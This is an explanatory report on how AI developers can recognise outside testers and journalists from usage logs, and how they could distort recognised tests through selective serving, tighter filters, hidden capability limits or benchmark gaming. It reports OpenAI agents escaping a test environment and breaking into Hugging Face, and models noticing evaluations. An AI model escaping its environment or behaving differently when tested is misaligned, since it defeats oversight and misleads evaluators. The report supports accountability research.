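# Shielding outside AI testers and journalists from the developer's own usage logs

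## Who tests AI models from outside, and why might they want to hide it?

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to text. The companies that train the best-known models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly keep them on their own computers and sell access over the internet. Customers use a chat app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send questions, or prompts, to the model and collect the answers. Outsiders who want to study how a model behaves usually have to reach it in the same ways. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most evaluators get the same access as ordinary users, and only a select few get earlier or deeper access.

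An outside tester is anyone who probes an AI model to learn how it behaves without working for its developer, the company that trains the model and usually also runs the service. A magazine can buy a kettle and test it without the manufacturer knowing, but someone testing ChatGPT has to send every prompt to the developer. The developer can keep a usage log of each exchange: the prompt, the answer, the time and the account used. It can therefore see what outside testers are doing.

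### From the keyboard to the log

Suppose a reporter wants to know how a chatbot answers a teenager in distress. As real testers do, she writes forty messages in the voice of a fifteen-year-old, signs up for an account and sends the first one.

If she uses the chat app, the service combines her message with the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and anything it has remembered from her earlier chats, then sends it all to a model on the developer's servers (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026, *Tracking Conversations*). Many chatbots work without a login but reserve features such as chat history for people who sign in, so the traffic is often linked to a name and an email address.

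If a colleague writes a script and sends the messages through the API, they are tied even more closely to an account. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, each request includes a secret key, and OpenAI counts the usage towards a particular organisation and a project within it. Each reply includes a unique request number. Customers can also add their own number to a request, which OpenAI logs for most common uses so that its support staff can check whether and when the request arrived.

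An automatic check may also run between the prompt and the answer. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a set-up in which a request that fails the check stops and no text appears.

According to OpenAI's documentation on customer data, its "abuse monitoring logs" may contain prompts, responses and the verdicts of its automatic classifiers. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Some API features store conversations until the customer deletes them. OpenAI classes account details, usage statistics and billing records separately as system data. With OpenAI's approval, some customers can get zero data retention, a setting that keeps their prompts and responses out of the monitoring logs, with some exceptions.

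Companies other than the developer may also learn of the conversation. Jazlan and colleagues opened fresh accounts on 20 popular chatbot sites, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each and recorded the network traffic. Seventeen of the sites shared information with at least one other company, and three sent readable pieces of the conversation to an outside analytics tool.

### The people who test, and what they need from the developer

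Contracted evaluators work with the developer's agreement, often before a model's release. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described three kinds of outside evaluation at the company during a 2024 workshop: recruited experts who look for new risks, specialist assessments with partners such as government AI safety institutes, and independent research that the company supports. Contracted evaluators depend on the developer for nearly everything, including early access and, in some cases, funding. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that these arrangements are voluntary. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can walk away without penalty.

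Academics mostly use ordinary accounts, sometimes with free credits or a place on a research access programme. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, who test models themselves, note in their proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that researchers often use the same account for other projects, so losing it over one study can stop several.

Academics have already studied the reporter's question. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine models in conversations of up to ten exchanges with simulated users, each assigned a vulnerability and an intention. The requests went through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers.

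Journalists need a working account on the product their readers use and a press office at the developer that responds to their questions. Some of them test on a schedule. NewsGuard, a news-rating company, tested eleven chatbots on ten false claims from the news in January 2026 for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). A series like that only works if the tester still has access every quarter. Campaign groups rely on the same consumer accounts, often without the backing of a newsroom's lawyers or a university's reputation.

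Public auditors work for a government or a legislature. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), for example, reports to Congress, and its November 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* covers covert tests of four chatbots. Public bodies can buy an account like anyone else, but they have so far relied largely on cooperation for access inside a company. Brundage and colleagues describe the deeper access that some government institutes have had as collaborative, and participation in outside assessment generally as voluntary.

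*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a spectrum from a few evaluators embedded in the company, who have extensive access, to a large body of outside auditors, who have little access but depend less on the company. The embedded evaluators are best placed to find a problem, but they may also have the most to lose by reporting it.

### Announced and covert tests

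In an announced test, the developer knows that a test is under way and who is running it. The tester usually has a contract and often has special access. In a covert test, the tester withholds their identity, the fact that they are testing, or both.

Telling the developer about a test in advance can help testers find more. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff on an early audit of one of the company's models by the evaluation group now known as METR. After reading the final report, the staff thought they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the method. This is a real argument for openness, since the developer often knows best where its model is weak. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the company could share the same knowledge without watching the test, and that independence may be worth some wasted effort.

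When testers announce themselves, the developer can also set terms. Goyal and colleagues give the recent example of an outside investigation that took place after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working through seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. These limits don't make the findings false, but they do mean that OpenAI helped decide what the researchers could find.

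Covert testing has a longer history on social media. Researchers there set up synthetic accounts, known as sock puppets, and watch what a platform shows them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) attributes the reliance on outside tests partly to legal limits and partly to platforms' unwillingness to cooperate. Covert tests of an AI model are especially useful for finding out what an ordinary user gets. They are poorly suited to other questions, such as how the model works internally, which nobody can inspect from a consumer account.

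Covert tests vary in how well they are hidden. A professor who tells nobody about the study but signs up with a university email address has run a covert test, though a poorly hidden one.

### Four things to fear

The reporter has paid for her account with the newspaper's credit card. She has four reasons to worry about the log.

The developer may identify the journalist. The payment record points to her newspaper, and her messages show what the story is about. The developer could learn of the article weeks before she calls for comment and use that time to prepare its answer or try to work out who tipped her off. This exposure is a harm even if it has no further consequences.

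The company may also punish her, even if nobody there bears a grudge. Her messages are meant to look like those of a child at risk, and an automatic filter may well treat them as a breach of the rules. OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns businesses that a high-confidence violation blocks the individual user's identifier, that OpenAI cannot currently unblock it, and that the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. If the newspaper runs other tools on the same account, her colleagues could lose those too.

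A more serious possibility is that the developer deliberately retaliates. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that leading companies' terms let them close researchers' accounts without appeal or explanation, or take legal action. They also report that fear of these measures alone changes what people study, and that some choose milder tests over the ones that matter. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had done such research, so it misses anyone the risk deterred entirely. At the Stanford workshop, Deb Raji, an auditor and researcher, also listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face.

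The answers themselves may then mislead the tester. Volkswagen did this deliberately with emissions tests. Its cars carried software that used the steering wheel, speed and air pressure to detect a test, and ran the emission controls properly only then. Bucknall and colleagues argue that an AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows about the tests already and the model never leaves its control. They describe an opportunity and an incentive, but offer no case of an AI developer doing it.

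Unrepresentative answers can also arise without bad intent. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts, within seconds of each other, to the chat apps and the APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The comparison covered seven systems and nine sets of test questions. The API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between two successive versions, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

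The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the app by adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' hidden instructions and changing the settings, but they could not reliably close the gap. They also could not confirm that the app and the API were running exactly the same model, which may be part of the explanation. They used new anonymous accounts, and the gap could have appeared even if nobody at the companies noticed them. If her colleague's script tests the API, the reporter may be writing about answers that no teenager using the app would see.

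Finally, the developer may collect her questions. A test set loses its value once the company has it, because questions that leak into training data can raise a model's score without improving the behaviour they were meant to measure. Benchmark makers already guard against this. Bucknall and colleagues cite the reasoning test ARC-AGI, whose organisers ran OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept the fully private set away from the company's API. In the reporter's case, the developer could fix only the replies to her forty messages. A follow-up article a year later would then report a great improvement, even though a child who phrased things differently would still get the old answer.

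Training is only one way that can happen. OpenAI states that since March 2023 it has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. Consumer chat apps often train on conversations by default. Jazlan and colleagues describe controls that let users opt out, so the reporter would have to find that setting. Even if she opts out, her messages may still be in a log that staff can read.

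### Why one remedy is not enough

A single fix, such as a false name, doesn't solve all of these problems. The forty messages stay in the log, where anyone who reads them can see that somebody is testing how the chatbot responds to teenagers in distress. A false name also does little against the automatic filter, which reacts to what she writes.

A developer's promise not to sue good-faith testers (a legal safe harbor) would still allow it to suspend their accounts, so Longpre and colleagues also ask for a promise not to do that (a technical safe harbor). A company that kept both promises could still practise selective serving, which means giving a tester it recognises a different model, setting or safeguard from the one other users get. A reporter served this way would publish wrong findings about what other users get.

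Some measures that protect testers from one risk expose them to another. Zero data retention would address much of the worry that the developer keeps testers' questions, but OpenAI customers have to apply for it, which reveals who they are to the company. Checking for selective serving means sending the same questions from a second account and comparing the answers, which gives the developer the questions twice.

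The developer also has legitimate reasons to look at the logs. Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with sets. Each side, the model owner *M* and the evaluator *E*, has a set *P* of things it wants to keep private and a set *R* of things it requires from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when *P*<sub>M</sub> overlaps with *R*<sub>E</sub> and *P*<sub>E</sub> overlaps with *R*<sub>M</sub>, meaning each side needs something the other wants to withhold. The reporter needs to know which model answered her, and the company may prefer not to disclose this. The company wants to see messages like hers because some of them come from real fifteen-year-olds.

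## What can a developer learn from its logs about who is testing?

A developer can recognise a tester by who she is or by what she asks. If a reporter tries to hide her identity by signing up for ChatGPT at home, with a new email address that doesn't mention her newspaper, OpenAI still receives a good deal of information about her before she types her first prompt.

### What an account gives away

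According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), which covers ChatGPT, the company collects the name, contact information, date of birth, payment information and past transactions associated with a user's account. The user's browser or phone also supplies account telemetry, meaning data about the user rather than the prompt. This includes device identifiers, the time zone, the time of each request and the IP address, which OpenAI uses to determine the user's approximate location.

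Other people can also reveal who she is. When a ChatGPT user chooses to connect their phone contacts, OpenAI uploads the address book, checks which contacts have accounts and tells the user if others join later. If a colleague who has her details saved has done this, he could get a notice that she has signed up, and OpenAI would have a link between her new account and a newsroom. If she uses her work email, OpenAI may tell her employer that the account exists.

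OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company also occasionally asks users for a copy of a government-issued ID and makes no exceptions. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains that certain products and models may require verification before anyone can use them. A person photographs a physical passport or similar document and may have to add a selfie. An organisation gives its legal name and address, and sometimes a tax number. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, so a tester who needs two verified accounts has to find a second person. OpenAI may block people who try to verify more than once.

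Anthropic runs similar checks on some users of Claude, its chatbot. Persona, an identity-checking company, holds the ID and the selfie, but Anthropic sets the rules and can open the records when needed, for example to review an appeal, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic added this "verification data" to its consumer policy in July 2026, according to *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026). The data includes facial geometry, or measurements of the face, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who someone is. Even if it does, an account that has passed the check is no longer anonymous.

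Anthropic's list otherwise looks much like OpenAI's. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* covers name, email address, phone number, payment details, IP address, device identifiers and "probabilistic identifiers". These last are usually combinations of details, such as browser, time zone and device type, that probably belong to one person even though thousands of people share each one.

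The reporter is writing as a fifteen-year-old from an account with an adult's date of birth. OpenAI uses personal data to estimate users' ages, and both companies may ask for proof of age. If her messages are convincing enough, they could prompt a request for the document she least wants to hand over.

A script that uses the API sends no cookies and needs no browser, so it exposes less of this telemetry. But its key is still linked to a paying organisation, and the developer keeps the billing record even under zero data retention.

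### How long the records last

How long a company keeps a conversation depends on the product and on whether an automatic filter has flagged the conversation. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers the Claude app, and its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* covers the API. Google has separate rules for its Gemini app and for Google Cloud, its computing service for businesses. The technology site Notebookcheck has summarised the Gemini app rules.

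| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT app (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if OpenAI bans the content or the account |
| OpenAI API (OpenAI) | Up to 30 days in the abuse logs | Longer if OpenAI reasonably needs them to prevent harm |
| Claude app (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years without the user's name if she allows training | Up to 2 years, and the filter's scores up to 7 years |
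| Claude API (Anthropic) | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years, and the filter's scores up to 7 years |
| Gemini app (Notebookcheck) | Until the user or an automatic timer deletes them; 72 hours if she turns off "Keep Activity" | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen them |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | No abuse log unless a filter detects suspicious activity | Up to 90 days |

Google has given different retention periods for the Gemini API, which it also sells outside Google Cloud. In late 2024, it told paying customers that it would log their prompts and answers for 55 days, according to an email that the programmer Simon Willison quotes (Willison (2024), in *Preview*). In its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google commits only to a "limited period of time".

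The right-hand column matters most to testers. Anthropic would normally delete an API test about capital cities within a month. A test about self-harm, fraud or weapons is much more likely to set off a filter, and Anthropic may then keep it for two years. Anthropic is therefore likely to keep a longer record of the tests its critics have most reason to run. Testers can also lengthen the record by accident. If the reporter clicks the thumbs-down button under a bad answer, Anthropic keeps the data attached to her feedback for five years.

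### Why companies keep logs, and who can read them

The companies keep logs mainly to catch misuse, which often can't be recognized from a single message. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each looks like an isolated failure until somebody sees them together. Spying and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many requests.

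To help catch misuse, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of log retention for its most capable models in June 2026, even for organisations that had zero data retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company softened the rule in September after business customers complained. Anthropic still held that catching sophisticated misuse means looking across sessions and accounts. Some attackers had used stolen customer credentials, so the company could not tell from the name on an account who was behind the traffic.

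Detecting attacks is a good reason to keep logs, but any system that can detect attackers can also detect testers. A researcher who wants to know how often a safeguard fails sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, just as an attacker does.

The companies limit which staff can read conversations. By default, Anthropic employees can't open chats in the consumer app. If a user shares a chat as feedback or the company needs to enforce its rules, only designated members of the Trust & Safety team, which handles misuse, may read it. For organisations under the 30-day rule, Anthropic also logs each time a reviewer opens a conversation, and reviewers can't alter the log.

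Authorised employees at Google Cloud may read flagged prompts and ask the customer for an explanation. This would put a covert tester in a difficult position, since a customer who fails to deal with the problem can lose access. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this review by default, so a large company gets more privacy than a lone researcher who signs up on the website.

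In the Gemini app, the reviewers include outside contractors as well as Google staff. According to Notebookcheck, Google disconnects each chat from the user's account before reviewers see it. This hides a reporter's name unless she has typed something that identifies her. Even when "Keep Activity" is off, Google uses chats to protect itself and the public, with help from human reviewers (Google, 2026).

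### How companies trace accounts to people

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude through distillation, or training one model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers with large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

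Anthropic attributed each campaign to a particular company "with high confidence" by comparing IP addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and request metadata, meaning details attached to a prompt rather than its text. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

Identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods linked the DeepSeek accounts to one another. Anthropic says the metadata then allowed it to "trace these accounts to specific researchers at the lab". In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans.

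Outside testers leave public clues that could help a developer put a name to an account. A professor's staff page may announce a study of chatbots and politics, and a journalist may ask people on social media for their stories about Claude.

Anthropic's report is strong evidence that a developer can trace a false account to a real person, but the evidence comes from the company itself. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed published its story. Anthropic didn't release the metadata, so outsiders can't check the attributions. It also didn't report how many campaigns it failed to trace or how many innocent accounts its detectors flagged.

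These campaigns were also far larger than the reporter's forty messages. The smallest, DeepSeek's, involved just over 150,000 exchanges. Academic studies can come closer to that size, since putting 1,500 questions to a model ten times under each of ten settings would take 150,000 requests.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small set of ChatGPT accounts that gathered information about people in the United States. The users hid their network addresses with virtual private networks (VPNs) and wrote emails presenting themselves as employees of a Hong Kong firm. But they were mostly active during business hours in mainland China, and they wrote their prompts in the simplified characters typical of the mainland rather than the traditional ones typical of Hong Kong. OpenAI concluded that they probably worked on the mainland.

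In another case, OpenAI tied a group of ChatGPT accounts and an API customer to the same romance scam, so using the app for one task and the API for another doesn't necessarily stop a developer from linking the two. Some of the scammers identified themselves, including one who asked the model for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. A third investigation began with a user who had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about covert influence operations. Investigators then searched the public internet for activity that matched the reports.

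The reporter could easily make the same mistake. If she uses her test account to edit a paragraph of the article, the logged text can identify her even if her payment card doesn't.

OpenAI hedges many of these conclusions with "likely" or "very likely" and says it couldn't verify what the scammers wrote about their earnings. The cases still show that its investigators read conversations closely and compare them with outside information.

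Companies also exchange what they find. Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. OpenAI's policy allows it to share information about users with others, including "industry peers", if it decides that someone has broken its terms. There's no sign that either company has shared information about outside testers, but someone who sends the same questions to several chatbots can't assume that each developer will see only its own part of the test.

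Anthropic responded to the distillation campaigns with stricter checks on educational accounts and security research programmes, because people running fraudulent accounts had often exploited them. Many outside testers get access through these same accounts and programmes, so the checks already affect them too.

### Spotting a test from the questions

Even if the reporter hides her identity completely, her messages can give the test away.

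Published benchmarks are the easiest tests to detect. The developer can download the questions and search its logs for them. Changing a few words does little to hide a question, because the developer can compare short overlapping runs of words, known as shingles. For example, "I feel alone at school every day" and "I feel alone at home every day" each contain five three-word runs and share two of them, "I feel alone" and "feel alone at". Together the sentences contain eight distinct runs, so a common measure of similarity (shared runs divided by all distinct runs) gives 2/8, or 0.25. Most unrelated messages would score close to zero.

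Google Cloud may create "anonymized shingles" and analyse usage patterns for what it calls its frontier models, currently only one version of Gemini 4. Google limits this work to keeping the service safe and checking that customers follow their agreements. But a technique that finds near-identical prompts from an attacker would also find them from a tester.

Volume and repetition can reveal a test even when every prompt is new. Anthropic gives an example from the distillation campaigns, a prompt telling the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The prompt would seem ordinary on its own, but Anthropic noticed it because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

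Much legitimate testing looks like distillation. Researchers often put the same instructions before every question to compare the answers. They also ask models to explain their reasoning and to grade other answers against a set of criteria, and the distillers did both. DeepSeek's accounts sent questions about dissidents and party leaders, as researchers studying political bias would. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, when testers also have the most reason to hurry.

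A filter for dangerous subjects can also catch testers. In September 2026, Tom's Guide reported in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* that Anthropic had cut off a group whose behaviour raised alarms. A team measuring how much Claude helps with dangerous biology would have to ask some questions that raise the same alarms.

A small test done by hand is harder to spot, but it can still look unusual. The reporter's account contains forty messages about distress and nothing else, while a real fifteen-year-old would probably also ask about homework, football or a film. An account used to ask about ten false news stories in one sitting, as might happen in NewsGuard's checks, would also stand out. Adding ordinary conversations would make these accounts less conspicuous, but it would take time and make the experiment less tidy.

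### When the model notices the test

The model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The Information reports that in Anthropic's tests, outputs from its Mythos model mentioned being in a test more often than those from the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This makes evaluations harder to trust, because a model that behaves differently in a test can be released with bad behaviour that nobody saw.

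The result is about what the models wrote, which is only a rough guide to what they recognised. A model could treat a conversation as a test without mentioning it, or mention a test when it was talking to a real customer.

Whether a model recognizes a test is also separate from whether the company does. Anthropic ran these evaluations itself, so it knew that every conversation was a test, but the models mentioned it only some of the time. The model normally sees only the reporter's text, not her payment card or IP address. It could suspect a test because her messages sound staged, even if nobody at the company knows who she is.

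Payment records and models that react to unnatural wording require different precautions. A false name and a different card help only with the payment record, so a reporter would also have to write realistic messages to reduce the chance that the model reacts. A fresh account helps a little with both problems, because it also removes any memory of the reporter's previous work.

If a model writes that a conversation looks like a test and the developer stores that text, staff could search the logs for such remarks. This would let them find testers with little effort, though it's a possibility rather than a documented practice.

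### Why most flags would be wrong

Testers are rare, so even an accurate detector would mostly flag other people. In a hypothetical service with 10 million accounts, 100 belong to outside testers. A detector that catches 90% of testers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 90 testers and 10,000 other people.

The detector finds 90 testers. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 accounts, or about 10,000. If an employee opens a flagged account at random, the chance that it belongs to a tester is 90 in 10,090, just under 1%.

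A second signal could be 1,000 times more likely for a tester than for anyone else. Perhaps half of testers pay with a card that belongs to a newsroom or university, compared with one in 2,000 other users. About 45 of the 90 testers would then have such a card, as would about 5 of the 10,000 people flagged by mistake. Of these 50 accounts, 45, or 90%, would belong to testers.

The same result follows from multiplying odds. Before any signal, the odds that an account belongs to a tester are about 1 to 100,000. The first flag is 900 times likelier for a tester (90% divided by 0.1%), and the second is 1,000 times likelier:

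(1 / 100,000) × 900 × 1,000 = 9

Odds of 9 to 1 are a 90% chance. Reaching this precision means the developer misses 55 of the 100 testers, 10 at the first step and 45 at the second.

Multiplying like this works only if the two signals are independent, meaning that an ordinary user who shows one is no more likely to show the other. Bursts of requests and repeated templates both come from running a script, so many ordinary businesses would show both, and the second would add little evidence. A payment card and the content of a conversation are closer to independent, so a tester who can hide only one of them can still become noticeably harder to identify.

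Being among many other users protects testers much less when the developer already knows which accounts to check. Suppose it checks only 1,000 accounts with links to news organisations, and 20 of them belong to testers. The same detector would flag 18 testers and about one other person.

The developer could sometimes identify a reporter without a detector. She will eventually ask the press office for comment, and she'll probably quote one of the chatbot's answers. Models usually word their answers differently each time, so a long quotation may match only one conversation. If the log still exists, searching it for the quotation could lead to her account. She could describe the answer instead, but then the company would find it harder to respond and readers would have less reason to believe her.

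False alarms make it risky to punish every flagged account, because the developer would suspend about 10,000 ordinary customers to catch 90 testers. They are much less of an obstacle to selective serving, because a developer that gave all 10,090 flagged accounts more careful answers would reach 90 of the 100 testers and change the service for about 0.1% of its users.

### What outsiders can't see

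The companies publish the purposes for which they may use data, but outsiders can't see which searches their staff run. Google Cloud says it uses flagged prompts only to check whether a customer has broken its rules. OpenAI's list for ChatGPT is broader and includes improving its services and conducting research, so an employee who read the reporter's messages to fix the chatbot's replies to teenagers could reasonably claim to be improving the service.

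Outsiders also can't tell whether any company's detection systems have a category for "journalist" or "auditor". Anthropic's and OpenAI's threat reports cover copiers, scammers and people running influence operations. They show that both companies can identify users, but not whether either has used this ability on testers. A company would have little reason to publish such a case, so the lack of one doesn't rule it out.

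Some customers can find out a little more. Anthropic offers eligible organisations audit logs that could show that someone had opened their data. Depending on where she lives, the reporter may have a right to ask OpenAI for her personal data and how it uses that data. But if she asks during the investigation, she draws attention to the account she is trying to keep unnoticed.

She would notice a suspension or a sudden request for her passport, though both can be routine. If someone at the company reads her forty messages and starts drafting a statement, nothing on her screen will change.

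## How could a developer distort a test it has recognised?

When a developer works out that an account belongs to a reporter, it controls every step between her question and the answer. It could give her a different model, tighten the safeguards on her account or quietly lower the quality of her answers. It could also correct only the answers she has asked about, or train its next model on her questions.

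Nobody has publicly shown that an AI developer did any of this to a particular auditor or journalist, but the two closest cases show that some of the methods work in practice. In 2025, Meta entered a customised model in a public ranking. In June 2026, Anthropic weakened its Claude Fable 5 model's answers on one subject, regardless of who asked, and didn't tell the affected users.

| Move | What in the log could set it off | Cost to the developer | Trace |
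|---|---|---|---|
| Serve a different model or setting | A recognised account, payment card or network address | Low if the other model is already running | Another account gets different answers |
| Tighten the safeguards | Flagged messages or a recognised account | More wrongly blocked requests | Refusals and notices the tester can see |
| Quietly lower the quality | A subject or a recognised account | Building the mechanism, and a scandal if it comes out | Almost nothing in a single answer |
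| Patch specific answers | The wording of the tester's questions | A few hours of staff time | Reworded questions still get the old answers |
| Train on the questions | Stored prompts, with or without a name | A place in a training run, and a broken promise if the terms forbid it | Scores rise on old questions but not on new ones |

### A different model or setting

A large AI service runs several models and uses software to choose which one handles each request. A developer could add a rule that sends the reporter's messages to a more careful model, or gives the usual one more time to reason. Her chat window would look the same. Better answers often cost more to produce, which is one reason a company might not give them to everybody, but the extra cost for forty messages would be negligible.

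An engineer would have to write a rule to switch how the system answers a recognised tester, and that would leave evidence inside the company. Outside the company, the only sign would be a difference between the answers the tester gets and those other users get. A model's answers vary so much anyway that the tester would need statistics to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

Meta knew its model would be tested on Chatbot Arena because it submitted the model itself, so it didn't need a log to recognise the test. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score for each model. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to please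 human voters.

Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised entries. But readers weren't told that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

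Meta also had many versions to choose from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million Arena votes covering 243 models. It also used a sample of live contests collected between January and March 2025 to identify who was testing unreleased models there. Meta had 27 private variants on the main ranking in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google had 10. Neither company had to publish the scores of the variants it didn't release.

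Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every model is equally good. If 27 identical models each get a score with a random error of about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. With two models, it will be about 6 points too high. In general, the expected highest of N measured scores is greater than the expected score of any one entry (E[max(b<sub>1</sub>, …, b<sub>N</sub>)] > E[b<sub>k</sub>]).

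How much this matters at the Arena is disputed. Singh and colleagues are inconsistent, putting the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena, the operator, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and that the spread determines the gain. The spread does have this effect, since doubling the random error in the example above would double the inflation. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as visitors cast new votes on the released model.

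Singh and colleagues also tested this on LMArena itself. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a company that can see both scores can still benefit from the noise by publishing only the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model finished further apart, at 1,059 and 1,097.

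Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine. It promised to mark some scores as provisional when a company had tested more than 10 variants at once. Willison thought LMArena's first public reply avoided the main problem, which was that companies could enter dozens of models and publish only the winner.

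### Tighter safeguards

A stricter filter on the reporter's account would block more of her messages or bring up a helpline number sooner. She would then write that the chatbot is safer than it is for a real fifteen-year-old. A developer could tighten the filter deliberately, but the same thing could happen to any account that keeps setting off filters. The developer would have a good explanation either way, so intent would be very hard to prove.

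Safeguards that apply to everyone can also change what a test measures. Claude Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners. Anthropic said at launch that separate AI classifiers would check requests to Fable. If one detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead and the user would get a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

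That average can mislead a tester, whose questions are rarely typical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the two models' abilities and safety, includes results from a set of programming tasks called Terminal-Bench 2.1. Fable scored 84.3%, against 88% for Mythos, but in 20.9% of Fable's attempts a safeguard was triggered and Opus 4.8 finished the task. An outsider who ignored the notices would have credited Fable with work that Opus 4.8 did.

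The Claude app switches to another model automatically. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, though customers can opt in to having another model answer. A script that saves only the text of each reply could miss the reason, and the tester might then count a blocked question as a failure by the model.

Anthropic has since changed the details. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the replacement model is Opus 5, which handles requests in areas such as virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm. This fallback depends on the subject of the request, and Anthropic hasn't described it as treating a reporter differently from anyone else who asks the same thing.

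### Quietly lower quality

Anthropic didn't want Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, to help other companies build the most advanced language models. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which described "new interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" for such requests. The card's examples were systems for the first, largest stage of training, software that spreads training over many machines, and the design of AI chips.

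These safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and Fable would not hand over to another model. Anthropic listed three methods it might use:

- Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for example by adding an instruction that the user can't see.
- A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it writes, which pushes its behaviour in a chosen direction.
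- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on that the service can switch on for some requests.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It argued that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. It also worried about speeding up rivals whose models might pose similar dangers with weaker protections.

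In the revised system card, Anthropic confirms that it launched a first version of these safeguards, which changed Claude's capabilities while it was running, and then replaced that version. Early prototypes had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Fortune's Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes the original measure as a switch to a less capable model, but the first system card had ruled that out.

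The backlash began within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that talk of AI safety is cover for monopoly (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere. The researcher Nathan Lambert asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for biology and cybersecurity (Interconnects, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*).

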